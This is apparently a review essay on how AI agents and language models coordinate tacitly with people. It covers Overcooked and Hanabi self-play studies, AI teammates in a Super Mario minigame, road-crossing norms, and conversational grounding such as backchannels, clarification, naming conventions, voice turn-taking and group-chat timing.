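People don't start out with the agent's habits. In a kitchen layout called Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents, which are trained with copies of themselves, stick to one direction for a given part of the task and keep bumping into the person until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents had learned to use only the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one.

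Self-play had already produced agents that beat human experts at Go, but Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to explain why this success doesn't carry over to cooperation. In a competitive game, the agent picks the move that earns it 3 points against a good opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 to both players, but its partner makes the wrong move and both get 1. The agent overestimates the other player in both games, which is harmless in the competitive one but can lead to the worst available result in the cooperative one.

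Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three agents in five kitchens. Two of the agents had practised only with AIs. The third, which had practised with a simple model that imitated recordings of human players, scored significantly higher than the other two. In some kitchens, it also did significantly better with people than people did with each other.

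The self-play agents did less badly with real people than with simulated ones, probably because real people learn. In the smallest kitchen, they always took the same route to the serving counter, even when someone was standing in the way, and players learned to stay clear of that corner. The team's score recovered because the human adjusted to the agent.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, depends even more on convention. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited supply of hints for telling each other what to play. Some self-play agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which no human would guess. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero out of a possible 25 when they played together.

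*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) cites a study by Siu and colleagues (2021) in which people gave poor ratings to a bot that did very well with other AIs. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), people preferred bots with hand-written rules based on how humans play. The best of these bots averaged 15 points with human partners, while pairs of people on a popular Hanabi website averaged 17. The two groups had different players, so the two-point gap is only a rough estimate of the loss from playing with a bot.

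The person's skill also matters. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes games in which players had random usernames and the AI agents paused before moving, to make it hard to tell who was human. The agents, whose training drew on human games, tended to work better with less experienced players. Experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, did clearly better with other experts. The groups were small, but the pattern is plausible, since experts share more conventions and so lose more when a partner doesn't know them.

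### Practising with a wider range of partners

Most later training methods try to prevent fixed habits by varying the practice partners. One of them, Fictitious Co-Play, trains an agent with a collection of self-play agents, including versions saved earlier in their training. It works only to the extent that these partners behave like people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. Tomato soup takes many extra steps in that kitchen, so none of the practice partners had made it, and the agent ruined the person's soup.

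*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method for producing partners with different conventions. In Coordination Ring, the method's agent was the only one whose average score with people exceeded the 3.25 they reached with an expert human (p = .045). The usual self-play convention suited people in about half of the situations where convention mattered, which helps explain why an agent that knows only that convention so often has trouble.

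In 2019, Carroll and colleagues also suggested training one agent on many kitchens so that it couldn't rely on the peculiarities of any of them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines this with training with varied partners. In a test where 73 people each played with six kinds of agent, the combination did better than the earlier methods. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), a study with 40 players, also counted collisions between person and agent per soup delivered. More experimenters should do this, because collisions measure failed adjustment more directly than the score does.

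### Language models as programmers of partners

The largest recent improvement came from general-purpose language models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of a game and two hours to write a program that could play it with partners it had never met. The models could test their program only against a copy of itself. The finished program played without further help from the model.

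The researchers then paired programs from separate sessions. The table gives average scores across six kitchens in a harder version of Overcooked, where scores can be negative.

| Agent | With its own copy | With an agent from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

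So the current frontier models have nearly closed the gap that Carroll and colleagues pointed out, at least when AIs work with each other. Memory of the test probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and the programs also worked together in two new ones. The models may still benefit from having read much of the same text, but people who coordinate with strangers also rely on shared background.

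AI partners also have to aim for compatibility. When Chirra and colleagues told models only to get the highest score with a copy, the more capable models wrote programs whose performance dropped more with unfamiliar partners, because those models were better at exploiting private conventions.

In Hanabi, the researchers used a bot that follows the conventions of an online community of human players. Fable's programs averaged 14.9 points with this bot, and none of the older methods reached 6. When Fable had the conventions in writing, its programs averaged 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. But with bots that imitate recorded human games, Fable's best average was about 19, roughly the same as the best older method.

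No live person took part in any of these tests. People can get impatient or change their minds about where to stand, and a bot that follows human conventions doesn't. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of effective coordination with people. The studies that paired people with a machine used much simpler AIs.

### A machine in a colleague's place

In most Overcooked experiments, the person and the AI have not played together before. In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) examined what happens when an AI replaces a familiar teammate.

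In Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), Kogut describes the results of an experiment in which 110 teams of two each played 12 rounds of Dash and Dine, a minigame in Super Mario Party. Players have one minute to fetch the ingredients for a recipe. Two teams played at a time, in the same room and on the same screen, so they also had to avoid running into the other team. After the sixth round, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams.

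Playing alone, the AI collected an average of 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for humans, and only 3% of people beat it. Based on individual skill alone, replacing one person with the AI would have raised a team's total from 12.8 to 13.9 ingredients per round, or about 9%. But in the first round after the change, teams with an AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept their members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the sixth. Over all six rounds, teams with an AI collected about three fewer ingredients each.

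Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that after the AI joined, people became worse at anticipating each other's movements and bumped into teammates more often. They also became less productive individually. In surveys, they reported less trust and motivation, and 84% preferred their human teammates, even though a good team result earned everyone a bonus. The AI therefore hurt the teams both by worsening coordination and by reducing people's effort. The players knew that a machine had replaced their teammate, so some of the drop in effort may come from that knowledge rather than from how the machine played.

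Any newcomer disrupts a team, and the 8% drop comes from comparing teams that had just received a new member with teams that had not. The researchers anticipated this problem and, according to an earlier summary of *Super Mario Meets AI*, also introduced new human players at random. When the interviewer asked Kogut whether the drop could be ordinary disruption, Kogut answered that only an AI newcomer also hurt the all-human team playing alongside. That is good evidence that the two kinds of newcomer have different effects, but it doesn't show how much of the 8% drop a human newcomer would have caused.

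Teams with low or medium skill gathered less after an AI joined, but the most skilled players' teams gathered slightly more. This result is a little at odds with the theory behind the experiment. Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut (2019), in their *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"*, predicted that automation would be harder for teams that coordinate by routine, yet according to Columbia's account, the skilled teams' routines helped them adapt to the AI. Perhaps skilled players had attention to spare for watching where the AI was going.

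Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia matched an AI's skill to that of human players in a game like Pong, in which players move a paddle to hit a ball. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that pairs of people still outperformed human-AI pairs and were better at reading and adjusting to their partner.

### Slowing the machine down

Part of the difficulty may be timing. A program can act many times while a person is still deciding where to go. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested this by changing only the speed of an Overcooked agent.

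The agent learned by self-play. In the first of two studies, it acted at its native speed of once per game frame. In the second, the researchers made it wait between actions for as long as people typically do. The analysis covers 91 people who played with the fast version, 85 who played with the slow one, and 62 pairs of people. Everyone played 20 episodes and earned 20 cents for each soup their team delivered.

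To compare the results, Roessling and colleagues divide the mixed team's score by that of the better unmixed team:

ratio = human-AI score ÷ the higher of the human-only and AI-only scores

A ratio above 1 would mean that a person and an AI achieve more together than people do with other people or AIs do with other AIs. The ratio was 0.13 at native speed and 0.75 at human speed.

Much of this enormous apparent improvement may come from a decrease in the ratio's denominator, the number of soups two AIs deliver together. Suppose that two people deliver 10 soups, two fast AIs deliver 50, and a person with a fast AI delivers 6.5. The ratio is 6.5/50, or 0.13. If the AIs are slowed down until two of them deliver only 10, as two people do, and the mixed team delivers 7.5, the ratio is 7.5/10, or 0.75. It has risen almost sixfold, although the mixed team has delivered only one more soup. These numbers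 are invented, but they fit two of the findings. Pairs of AIs lost their whole advantage over human pairs when they slowed down, and Roessling and colleagues write that matching the speed did not improve the team's overall performance.

The 0.75 is easier to interpret because the two kinds of unmixed team performed about equally well at human speed. A person with the AI therefore delivered roughly a quarter less soup than two people did. This measured loss may partly reflect unusually good human pairs. The researchers dropped participants who had missing data or did none of the necessary tasks, which removed 45% of the people recruited for human pairs but only 10% and 22% of those who played with the AI. One careless player probably disqualified a careful partner as well, so the remaining pairs contained two committed people.

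The AI's speed had a clearer effect on who did what. With the fast AI, people did more of every task than their partner, from filling pots to delivering soup. With the slow one, the partners divided the work, with the AI concentrating on putting onions in the pot and people doing more of the plating and delivering. A second measure of how evenly the partners shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39. Nobody had assigned these roles, and the players had no way to discuss them.

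Roessling and colleagues point out that their agent had practised only with partners as fast as itself. It had therefore not learned to deal with a person who takes half a second to turn round. Their experiment shows what happens when such an agent works with people, but an agent that had practised with partners of many speeds might not need slowing down. The self-play training also left the agent with arbitrary conventions, which could account for some of the remaining quarter.

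### Who goes first

Crossing the road is one of the most common situations outside games in which people have to time their actions to each other's without words. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, turned it into a six-second task at Tsinghua University in Beijing. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, on paths that cross, and they can only speed up or slow down. Both start with 50 points and lose points while they change speed. Whoever gets across first gains 50. A collision leaves the driver with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. The best possible combined score is therefore 150, when one passes ahead of the other and neither changes speed, and the worst is −250.

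The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people, none of whom knew who their partner was. They identified three principles by comparing encounters that went well with those that went badly.

The first is outcome predictability. A network trained on the recordings estimated, from moment to moment, the probability that the pedestrian would go first, that the car would, or that they would collide. From these, the researchers calculated the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

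h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If all three outcomes are equally likely, the entropy h is 1.58. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, h is 0.57. In good encounters, the entropy fell early because one player made it obvious who would go first. Before collisions, it stayed high until late.

Value alignment concerns how much each player gives way. Yang and colleagues express this as an angle from 0° (entirely selfish) to 90° (entirely altruistic) and add the two players' angles together. A pushy driver at 20° and a patient pedestrian at 70° total 90°, and the crossing goes smoothly. Two players at 30° total 60° and race each other, while two at 70° total 140° and both hang back.

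Finally, advantage awareness means letting the better-placed player go first. People generally gave way to whoever was closer or faster. When neither had a head start, the car tended to go first, perhaps because its driver had less to lose in a collision. Such differences serve as a convention because both players can see them. Two identical agents in identical positions would make the same choice and either collide or wait for each other.

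Yang and colleagues first tested five small, fast language models by letting them take over from a person for two seconds at a time in recorded encounters. Given only a description of the task, three increased the risk of collision without being any more likely to get across first. Telling them to work out the other player's intentions didn't solve this, and telling them to avoid collisions above all made them too cautious. When the prompt included the three principles, the same three models had a lower collision risk than people and got across first about as often.

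Language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy the decisions of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under each type of prompt. Another 24 people played against these networks, believing they were playing against each other. Pairs that included the norm-informed network had a combined score nearly four times that of pairs with the plain-prompt network, and 43% higher than that of human pairs. People also scored more with the norm-informed network than with any other network, so the gain did not come at their expense.

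The researchers also trained other networks to imitate the human recordings directly, then had all the networks play each other. None of these imitators did as well as the norm-informed network. The imitator trained only on the best encounters did worse than those also trained on bad ones, presumably because it had never learned how to get out of trouble. The live players did not face the imitators, so this comparison covers only how the networks play with one another.

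The norm-informed network's 43% lead over human pairs is less impressive than it sounds. It scored only 12% more than the cautious network, so the cautious network must have beaten human pairs by about 28%. One collision loses more than a perfect crossing earns, so a player can get most of that gain simply by avoiding collisions. The people in the original experiment were also paid according to their rank, which gave them a reason to outdo each other but none to maximize their combined score.

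Even so, replacing one of two people with a machine caused no measured loss in this case, and the players couldn't have been reacting to the idea of a machine. The researchers tested small models, and even smaller copies of one of them, on a single task with two paths and one decision. An agent can learn who goes first at this crossing without learning to drive, let alone learning the norms of a conversation.

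### When the partner can also talk

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether an AI partner coordinates better when it reasons about people's intentions and can tell them its own. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others believe and want theory of mind. The researchers built an agent on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old language model, and had 68 people make burgers with it in a version of Overcooked. Each person played with an agent that tried to infer their intentions and with one that didn't. The researchers also varied whether the person, the agent, both or neither could send messages.

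Whether the agent inferred people's intentions made no significant difference to the score, but inferring them helped people understand the agent and feel that it understood them better. They based this mostly on the agent's actions, such as whether its movements fitted theirs, and less on its messages. Teams in which both sides could send messages scored lowest. Most participants found messages a burden while cooking burgers.

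In fast work, explicit coordination can be a poor substitute for tacit coordination because writing a message takes time away from the task. A current model might write more useful messages than GPT-4o mini did, but people would still have to stop and read them. Zhang and colleagues did not include human partners, so their study doesn't show whether two people would have found the messages equally distracting.

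Coordination is harder with a third player, because an AI that joins two people has to fit in with whatever they are already doing together. Sheng and Paleja (2026) found in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that agents given standard training often failed to discover even a simple assembly line for three cooks. Giving agents extra points for handing things over made them pass objects back and forth without making progress. Sheng and Paleja instead rewarded actions that made a teammate more likely to follow up with something useful. They then trained the agent to recognize how its team was working and to steer the team towards patterns that had scored well before.

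The researchers tested the new agent with 30 people, in teams of two humans and one AI with limited communication. Teams with the new agent outscored teams with agents from earlier methods. Evidently, practicing with varied partners was not enough, and the agent also had to learn which ways of working together were worth encouraging. The experiment only compared AIs with other AIs, so it doesn't show whether two people would have done better with a third human cook.

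## Do AI partners give and read signs of understanding?

Partners who can talk still coordinate much of their conversation tacitly. When the surgeon says "It's coming from behind" and the anaesthetist answers "mm-hm", they have not agreed beforehand that "mm-hm" means "I heard you, I know what you mean, carry on". Short signals such as "mm-hm" or a nod, which show attention or understanding without taking a turn to speak, are called backchannels.

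"Grounding in Communication" (1991), by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, explains why such signals matter. In their account, a speaker's contribution to a conversation is complete only when the listener accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. The evidence can be a nod, a relevant reply, or doing what the speaker asked. If the anaesthetist frowns or says "Behind what?", the contribution isn't complete, and the two of them have to repair it before they can rely on it.

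How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what they are doing. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts air traffic control, where a misheard number can kill people, with small talk in a checkout queue. People tend to put in the least combined effort that their purpose requires, so one partner may work harder to spare the other, for example by choosing words the other already knows.

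### What a good listener does for the speaker

In 2000, Janet Bavelas, Linda Coates and Trudy Johnson tested what listeners contribute to a story. In each of 63 pairs of strangers, one person told the other about a close call. Some of the listeners' responses, such as nodding or saying "mm-hm", would have suited almost any story, while others, such as wincing as a car starts to skid, suited only that moment.

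The researchers distracted some listeners, for instance by having them keep track of words that began with T. These listeners responded less, and most of their specific responses disappeared. The distraction also affected the speakers, who told their stories less well, especially the endings, which should have been dramatic.

Nodding and saying "mm-hm" are also easier to fake than wincing at the right moment, which takes some understanding of what has just happened in the story. A person counting Ts can still nod, and a program can learn when people usually say "mm-hm" without following the story.

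### Asking when something is unclear

A listener who hasn't understood can ask for clarification. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) counted how often this happens in three collections of written conversations, using a language model to label each turn. WildChat and Bing Chat contain real users' conversations with OpenAI's models. In MultiWOZ, one person plays a customer and another plays the assistant.

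The main result is that LLMs were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up question. Both figures compare LLMs with their own users, who have a different role in the conversation. Comparing LLM assistants with human assistants gives more mixed results.

| | LLM as assistant | Human as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that seek or offer clarification | 2% | 2% |
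| User's follow-up questions for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| Assistant's turns that give much more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
| User's turns that correct the assistant or rephrase a request | up to 23% | up to 7% |

There is no measured loss in clarification, but the human and AI assistants received different kinds of requests. A customer who wants a cheap hotel in the north of town has made a fairly clear request, whereas chatbot users often ask for something open-ended, such as a cover letter. Human assistants would probably have asked more questions given the vaguer requests. Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the collections make direct comparison difficult.

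The largest difference is that LLMs over-respond. If a user types "story about a dragon, with a plan", a person might ask which of the two to start with. An LLM often supplies a plan, a story and some advice on writing stories, so that something is bound to fit. The extra text is easy for the model to produce, but the user has to read it all to find the useful part.

Misunderstandings also came in runs. In WildChat, users had to correct the model or rephrase a request 12% of the time at the start of a conversation, and 30% of the time right after a turn in which they had already done so. One failure may well cause the next, but some requests are harder than others, which alone would produce runs.

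Shaikh and colleagues turned 1,740 opening requests from WildChat into a test called RIFTS. Some requests call for a clarifying question, such as "I need to remove a heart" or a piece of code with no instructions. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random behaviour. They almost always answered directly, so they scored 96% on requests that needed no question and 2% on the rest.

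A small Llama model scored 54% when a second program predicted which requests needed a question and prompted it to ask one. The model was evidently able to ask questions but didn't by default. The test has a weakness, because the researchers also used such predictions to decide which requests needed a question. It is debatable, for example, whether "What causes tailbone pain?" needs one.

All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. In the teamwork tests by Wu and colleagues, current frontier models were good at getting missing facts from their teammates. But those tests made it clear that the models were in a team whose members held different information, while a lone user with a vague request gives no such hint.

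### How a bracket becomes "the duck"

Evidence of understanding also lets people say less the next time. Suppose two technicians are sorting spare parts. One says, "I need the grey bracket with the bent lip and two holes on one side." The other asks, "Bit like a duck's bill?" and the first says, "Yeah, that." Ten minutes later the first technician asks for "the duck's bill one" and the other says "got it", and by the afternoon the first technician just says "duck".

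Psychologists call this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners about how to refer to something. The technicians never discussed what to call the bracket, and a third technician who walked in and heard "duck" wouldn't know what it meant. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) measured this disadvantage in people and in AI models that can process images. These outsiders received the messages from such conversations out of order or without the earlier ones, and generally had more trouble interpreting the later messages.

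Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs established the standard experiment in 1986. A director and a matcher have the same 12 abstract figures, made of simple geometric shapes, in different orders. The director describes the figures one by one so that the matcher can put them in the director's order, and they do this six times. Directors used about 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last.

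Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment online with pictures of 12 baskets, which have no obvious names, and gave the matcher four extra baskets. People and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 filled the two roles in every combination, 89 pairs in all, and communicated by typing. Participants knew their partner might be an AI, but not whether it was.

Pairs of people placed about 80% of the baskets correctly in the first round and more than 90% in the fourth, while using fewer words each time. When GPT-5.2 was the director and a person was the matcher, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points per round. When a person was the director and GPT-5.2 was the matcher, accuracy started lower than in any other combination and didn't improve, although these pairs exchanged the most words.

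As a matcher, GPT-5.2 gave many signs of understanding. People typed "ok" or "got it", while GPT-5.2 tended to repeat the whole description, as in "Placed the tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles". Repeating a message is normally stronger evidence of understanding than "got it", which is why pilots read instructions back to the control tower. But GPT-5.2 sometimes repeated a description and then picked the wrong basket, so a director who trusted the reply would have moved on too soon.

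Some of the decline with GPT-5.2 as director happened because it occasionally described the baskets in the wrong order after the first round, a mistake unrelated to grounding. The researchers had also switched off its reasoning so that it would answer quickly. In that main experiment, the accuracy of pairs of AIs fell from 92% to 77% over the four rounds. In a follow-up with reasoning switched on, it stayed between 83% and 100%. This only hints that reasoning would prevent the decline, because the researchers ran each follow-up setting just once or twice and without any people. Reasoning didn't make the AIs more concise.

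### Two people, two AIs, or one of each

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) found that pairing people with LLMs itself causes problems. The first experiment included 109 people and used GPT-5. Partners took turns describing ten abstract figures, each of which appeared once in each of five blocks. The other partner could choose a figure but not reply, and both then saw whether the choice was right.

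| Pair | Correct in first block | Correct by the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |

The experiment measured this loss by comparing a person and an AI in the same role in the same game. Two copies of GPT-5 ended up more accurate than two people, so the loss isn't because the AI is generally unable to do the task. The GPT-5 pairs used long geometric descriptions, while people mostly used comparisons such as "the ice skater". In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt.

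In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its messages short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages became about as brief as people's, but human-AI pairs were still significantly less accurate than pairs of people. Suspicion of machines is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, since 59% of these participants thought their partner was human.

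A better explanation may be that GPT-5 and people see different things in the same figure. "Leaping dancer" is a good name only if the listener can find the dancer. Two people usually can, and so can two copies of the same model. The self-play agents in the kitchen had a similar problem, because what they shared with their copies did not help them work with a human partner.

Two copies of a model may use the same words because they settled on them together, or because any two copies would. To distinguish these possibilities, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with recordings of 42 pairs of people. They then created artificial pairs by combining messages from two real pairs that had described the same figure at a similar stage. If partners develop their own vocabulary, real pairs should share more wording than artificial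 ones.

The odds that a person's turn contained shared wording were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in comparison pairs, but about 98% of GPT-5's turns contained it in both. This is partly because GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, and two long descriptions of the same shape are bound to have words in common. Late in the game, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while GPT-5 still used about 90%.

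GPT-5 had fewer chances to shorten its descriptions because its sessions ended as soon as it gave away a hidden label. Each piece came up 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people. But people began shortening theirs at the second mention. *TRACE* (2026) mentions similar results from 2025 for other leading models, which departed from human patterns on at least three of four measures of grounding.

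### Training a model to say less

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to be brief. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) added a reason in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. Their speaker model writes four descriptions of a picture, and a listener model guesses the picture from each. Training then favours the shortest description that worked over every longer one and every one that failed. If descriptions of twelve, seven and five words succeed and one of three words fails, training favours the five-word one.

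The researchers then had the trained model describe pictures to people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and listeners' success rose by 16%. With abstract figures, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster as the game went on. The model had to be rewarded for both success and brevity. When trained only for success, it wrote slightly longer messages over time. A simulated listener did little better than chance with messages from a model trained only for brevity.

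The person only listened in these games, so the games don't show whether the model would adopt a name the person proposed, which GPT-5 often failed to do. They also used only four pictures at a time. Still, the results suggest that today's models are long-winded because of what developers reward, and that long-windedness isn't built into language models.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models on television scripts instead, using passages where a character refers to something a second time in fewer words. In a word-guessing game, models without this training, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often became wordier with repetition. After training, a small Gemma model went from 42 characters per message to 31, while people got down to 17.

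That human figure leaves out the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their wording, apparently because some thought the rules required it. Vaduguru and colleagues also found human speakers who never settled on a name, and the people listening to them took longer to respond. A team that replaced such a speaker with an AI would lose less than the averages for more consistent people suggest.

### Listening while speaking

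Most backchannels occur while the other person is still talking, so a voice assistant that waits for silence can't produce them. Full-duplex voice models can, because they listen and speak at the same time, but they don't yet do so uniformly. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), which covers English and Japanese, found that each model behaved differently and that results varied between languages and between casual conversation and question answering.

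The usual test plays the model a recording of someone speaking and checks whether the model takes the turn. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), a good model should take the turn when the speaker finishes or interrupts it, stay quiet when the speaker only pauses, and be able to say "mm-hm" without taking the turn.

Such tests usually lack a human comparison. Soltani and Boulianne (2026), in *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, scored real people in the same way, using telephone calls between Canadian French speakers, mostly friends and relatives. The table compares these people with PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model from Nvidia.

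| | PersonaPlex | People |
|---|---|---|
| Backchannels per minute | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Took the turn when a backchannel was due | 49% | 27% |
| Took the turn when the speaker only paused | 45% | 19% |
| Took the turn when the speaker had finished | 79% | 77% |
| Average delay before taking it | 0.88 seconds | 0.17 seconds |

PersonaPlex backchannelled as often as people did, but it cut in on more than twice as many pauses. The pause result is based on 150 clips and is well outside the margin of error. The backchannel results come from only 37 clips, so the difference between 49% and 27% could be chance. People's own scores were imperfect because friends on the telephone sometimes jump in during a pause, so a perfect score would be unnatural.

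PersonaPlex is an English-language model, so the French recordings are an unfair test of how often it interrupts. On the original English recordings it interrupted only 30% of pauses, though there is no human score for comparison. PersonaPlex probably understood little of the French, yet it still said the equivalent of "mm-hm" at a human rate. These backchannels were like the responses of Bavelas's listeners who were counting Ts, and a caller who took them as evidence of understanding would have been wrong.

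More backchannels can also bring more interruptions. *Context Spanning* (2026) describes a new voice model that learned to backchannel from recorded conversations. The model produced far more backchannels, but it took the turn more often when it shouldn't have.

Part of the difficulty is that people start preparing a reply before the other speaker has finished. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems at detecting the end of a speaker's turn. The best caught 84.5% of the endings, with a typical delay of 0.37 seconds. The French speakers started to answer after 0.17 seconds on average. Soltani and Boulianne had selected exchanges with short gaps, which lowers that figure, but 0.17 seconds is too short for anyone to hear a silence, decide that the turn is over, and compose an answer. People must be anticipating the ending.

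### When to speak up in a group chat

Even a useful remark can come at the wrong moment in a group conversation. An AI that posts hotel prices while everyone is still choosing a city interrupts them, and one that posts prices after they have booked is too late. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PITCH, a test of this timing.

In one study, 89 people held 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four, either planning a trip or event or discussing research. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 messages that an AI could usefully have contributed. For each message, group members marked the best moment for it to appear, a range of acceptable moments, or that it shouldn't appear at all. The median message was 67 words long and the median conversational turn was 10, so a badly timed message would be hard to ignore.

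Fifteen models were given the finished messages and had to decide only when to post them. In the realistic version, a model sees the conversation one turn at a time and decides whether to post the message now. Once it decides to post, it cannot change its mind. Across 28 setups, some with extra reasoning, models 19.0% of the time chose a moment that at least one participant considered ideal. They chose a moment within at least one participant's acceptable range 50.5% of the time, compared with 25.5% for a random choice.

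Nearly all the other placements were too early. Models posted before anyone's acceptable range had begun in 46.4% of cases, and after everyone's had ended in only 1.0%. When they could read the whole conversation first, 92.7% of their choices were acceptable to at least one person. So they can recognize a good moment in hindsight, but they often post before it comes. In the reasoning the researchers could inspect, 92.8% of the models' justifications for posting were that the message was relevant, and the models weighed waiting in only 0.14%.

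The test's rules also make early errors likely, because a model has to say no correctly dozens of times in a row to do well. Even a model with a 5% chance of saying yes at each turn has a 64% chance of posting the message within 20 turns (1 − 0.95²⁰).

People find this hard too. Lay people who had not been in the conversations saw them turn by turn, as the models did, and had a small cash incentive to get it right. They hit an ideal moment 23.7% of the time and posted too early 39.7% of the time. The best model setup, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, hit an ideal moment 32.8% of the time. There were at most a few hundred human placements, so the gap between 19.0% and 23.7% is weak evidence of a loss, and a team that picked the best model might do no worse than it would with a stranger.

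A colleague taking part in the conversation, however, knows things a stranger doesn't, such as who is keen on the trip and who is about to change the subject. Wang, Yu and colleagues collected the participants' own choices only afterwards, when they knew how the conversation had gone. Even then, the moment one participant chose matched another's ideal moment only about 41% of the time, though others found it acceptable 76% of the time. A team would need to know how well group members would choose during a live conversation, which is unknown.

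### What the AI never gets to see

Clark and Brennan also pointed out that grounding depends on the medium. Face to face, a speaker can see a frown halfway through a sentence and start again, but a typed message arrives only once it is complete, so the writer can't adjust it midway to the reader's reaction. If someone spends forty seconds on a reply, deletes "sorry, I don't follow" and sends "ok", a chatbot usually receives only "ok", while a colleague at the next desk might have heard them sigh.

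In text, a person has to replace a tacit signal of confusion with an explicit one, such as typing "I'm lost, go back to the second step". This takes time, and the person has to notice and admit their confusion. People who don't bother will get an answer that assumes they understood. The AI can find out whether they did only by asking, so its habit of answering at length without asking does more harm in text than it would in person.

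Speaking to an AI doesn't necessarily solve this. Many voice assistants convert speech into text, pass the text to a language model and read out its answer. The conversion can remove hesitation and emphasis before they reach the language model. These assistants can also be slow. The simple ones that Soltani and Boulianne built took seven to eight seconds to reply. Most of that delay came from the language model writing its answer, and the conversion added little.

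Comparing people and a model on the same interface can help separate the interface's limits from the model's. In the basket game, people typed to each other without seeing or hearing their partner, and still developed short names and became more accurate. They saw dots while their partner was typing, a cue that GPT-5.2 apparently didn't have. That small cue can hardly explain why descriptions stayed long round after round with GPT-5.2, so most of the difference must come from the model.

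PersonaPlex also received the speaker's voice, including the pauses, and still mistook many pauses for the end of a turn. In the group chats, by contrast, people who had only the transcript did about as badly as the models. Much of the difficulty in the group chats comes from what a transcript leaves out and from not knowing where the conversation is going.

Cameras and microphones could restore some of the missing signals, but a model also has to interpret them. Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, noted that machines could already recognize facial expressions but had trouble with the context. A frown during an explanation may mean that the listener is confused, disagrees or is thinking about something else. A colleague can often tell which from what was just said, and can ask when that isn't enough.

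## Can an AI agent learn a group's unwritten rules?

The junior doctor in the operating theatre noticed that everyone had stopped chatting, and so saved a question for later. Nobody had told the doctor to do this, and the hospital had probably never written the rule down. Most groups have many such norms, about who may interrupt whom, how long a message should be or when a joke is welcome, and newcomers pick up most of them without being told. An AI agent that joins a team's group chat has to learn them the same way, or the team has to put up with its mistakes.

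### How people learn the ropes

The psychologist Edgar Schein described socialization as "learning the ropes" in *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management*. *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977; final version 1979) distinguished six choices that organizations make about newcomers. One, according to QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, is whether newcomers go through shared experiences as a group or have their own individually. Another is whether an experienced colleague in a similar job shows the newcomer how things work.

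In their 1982 model, Richard Moreland and John Levine add that the group has to accept the newcomer. *Group socialization* describes five stages with matching roles: prospective member, new member, full member, marginal member and ex-member. Each change of role depends on both the person and the group, so someone can know every rule and still be a new member because the others haven't decided to accept them as a full one.

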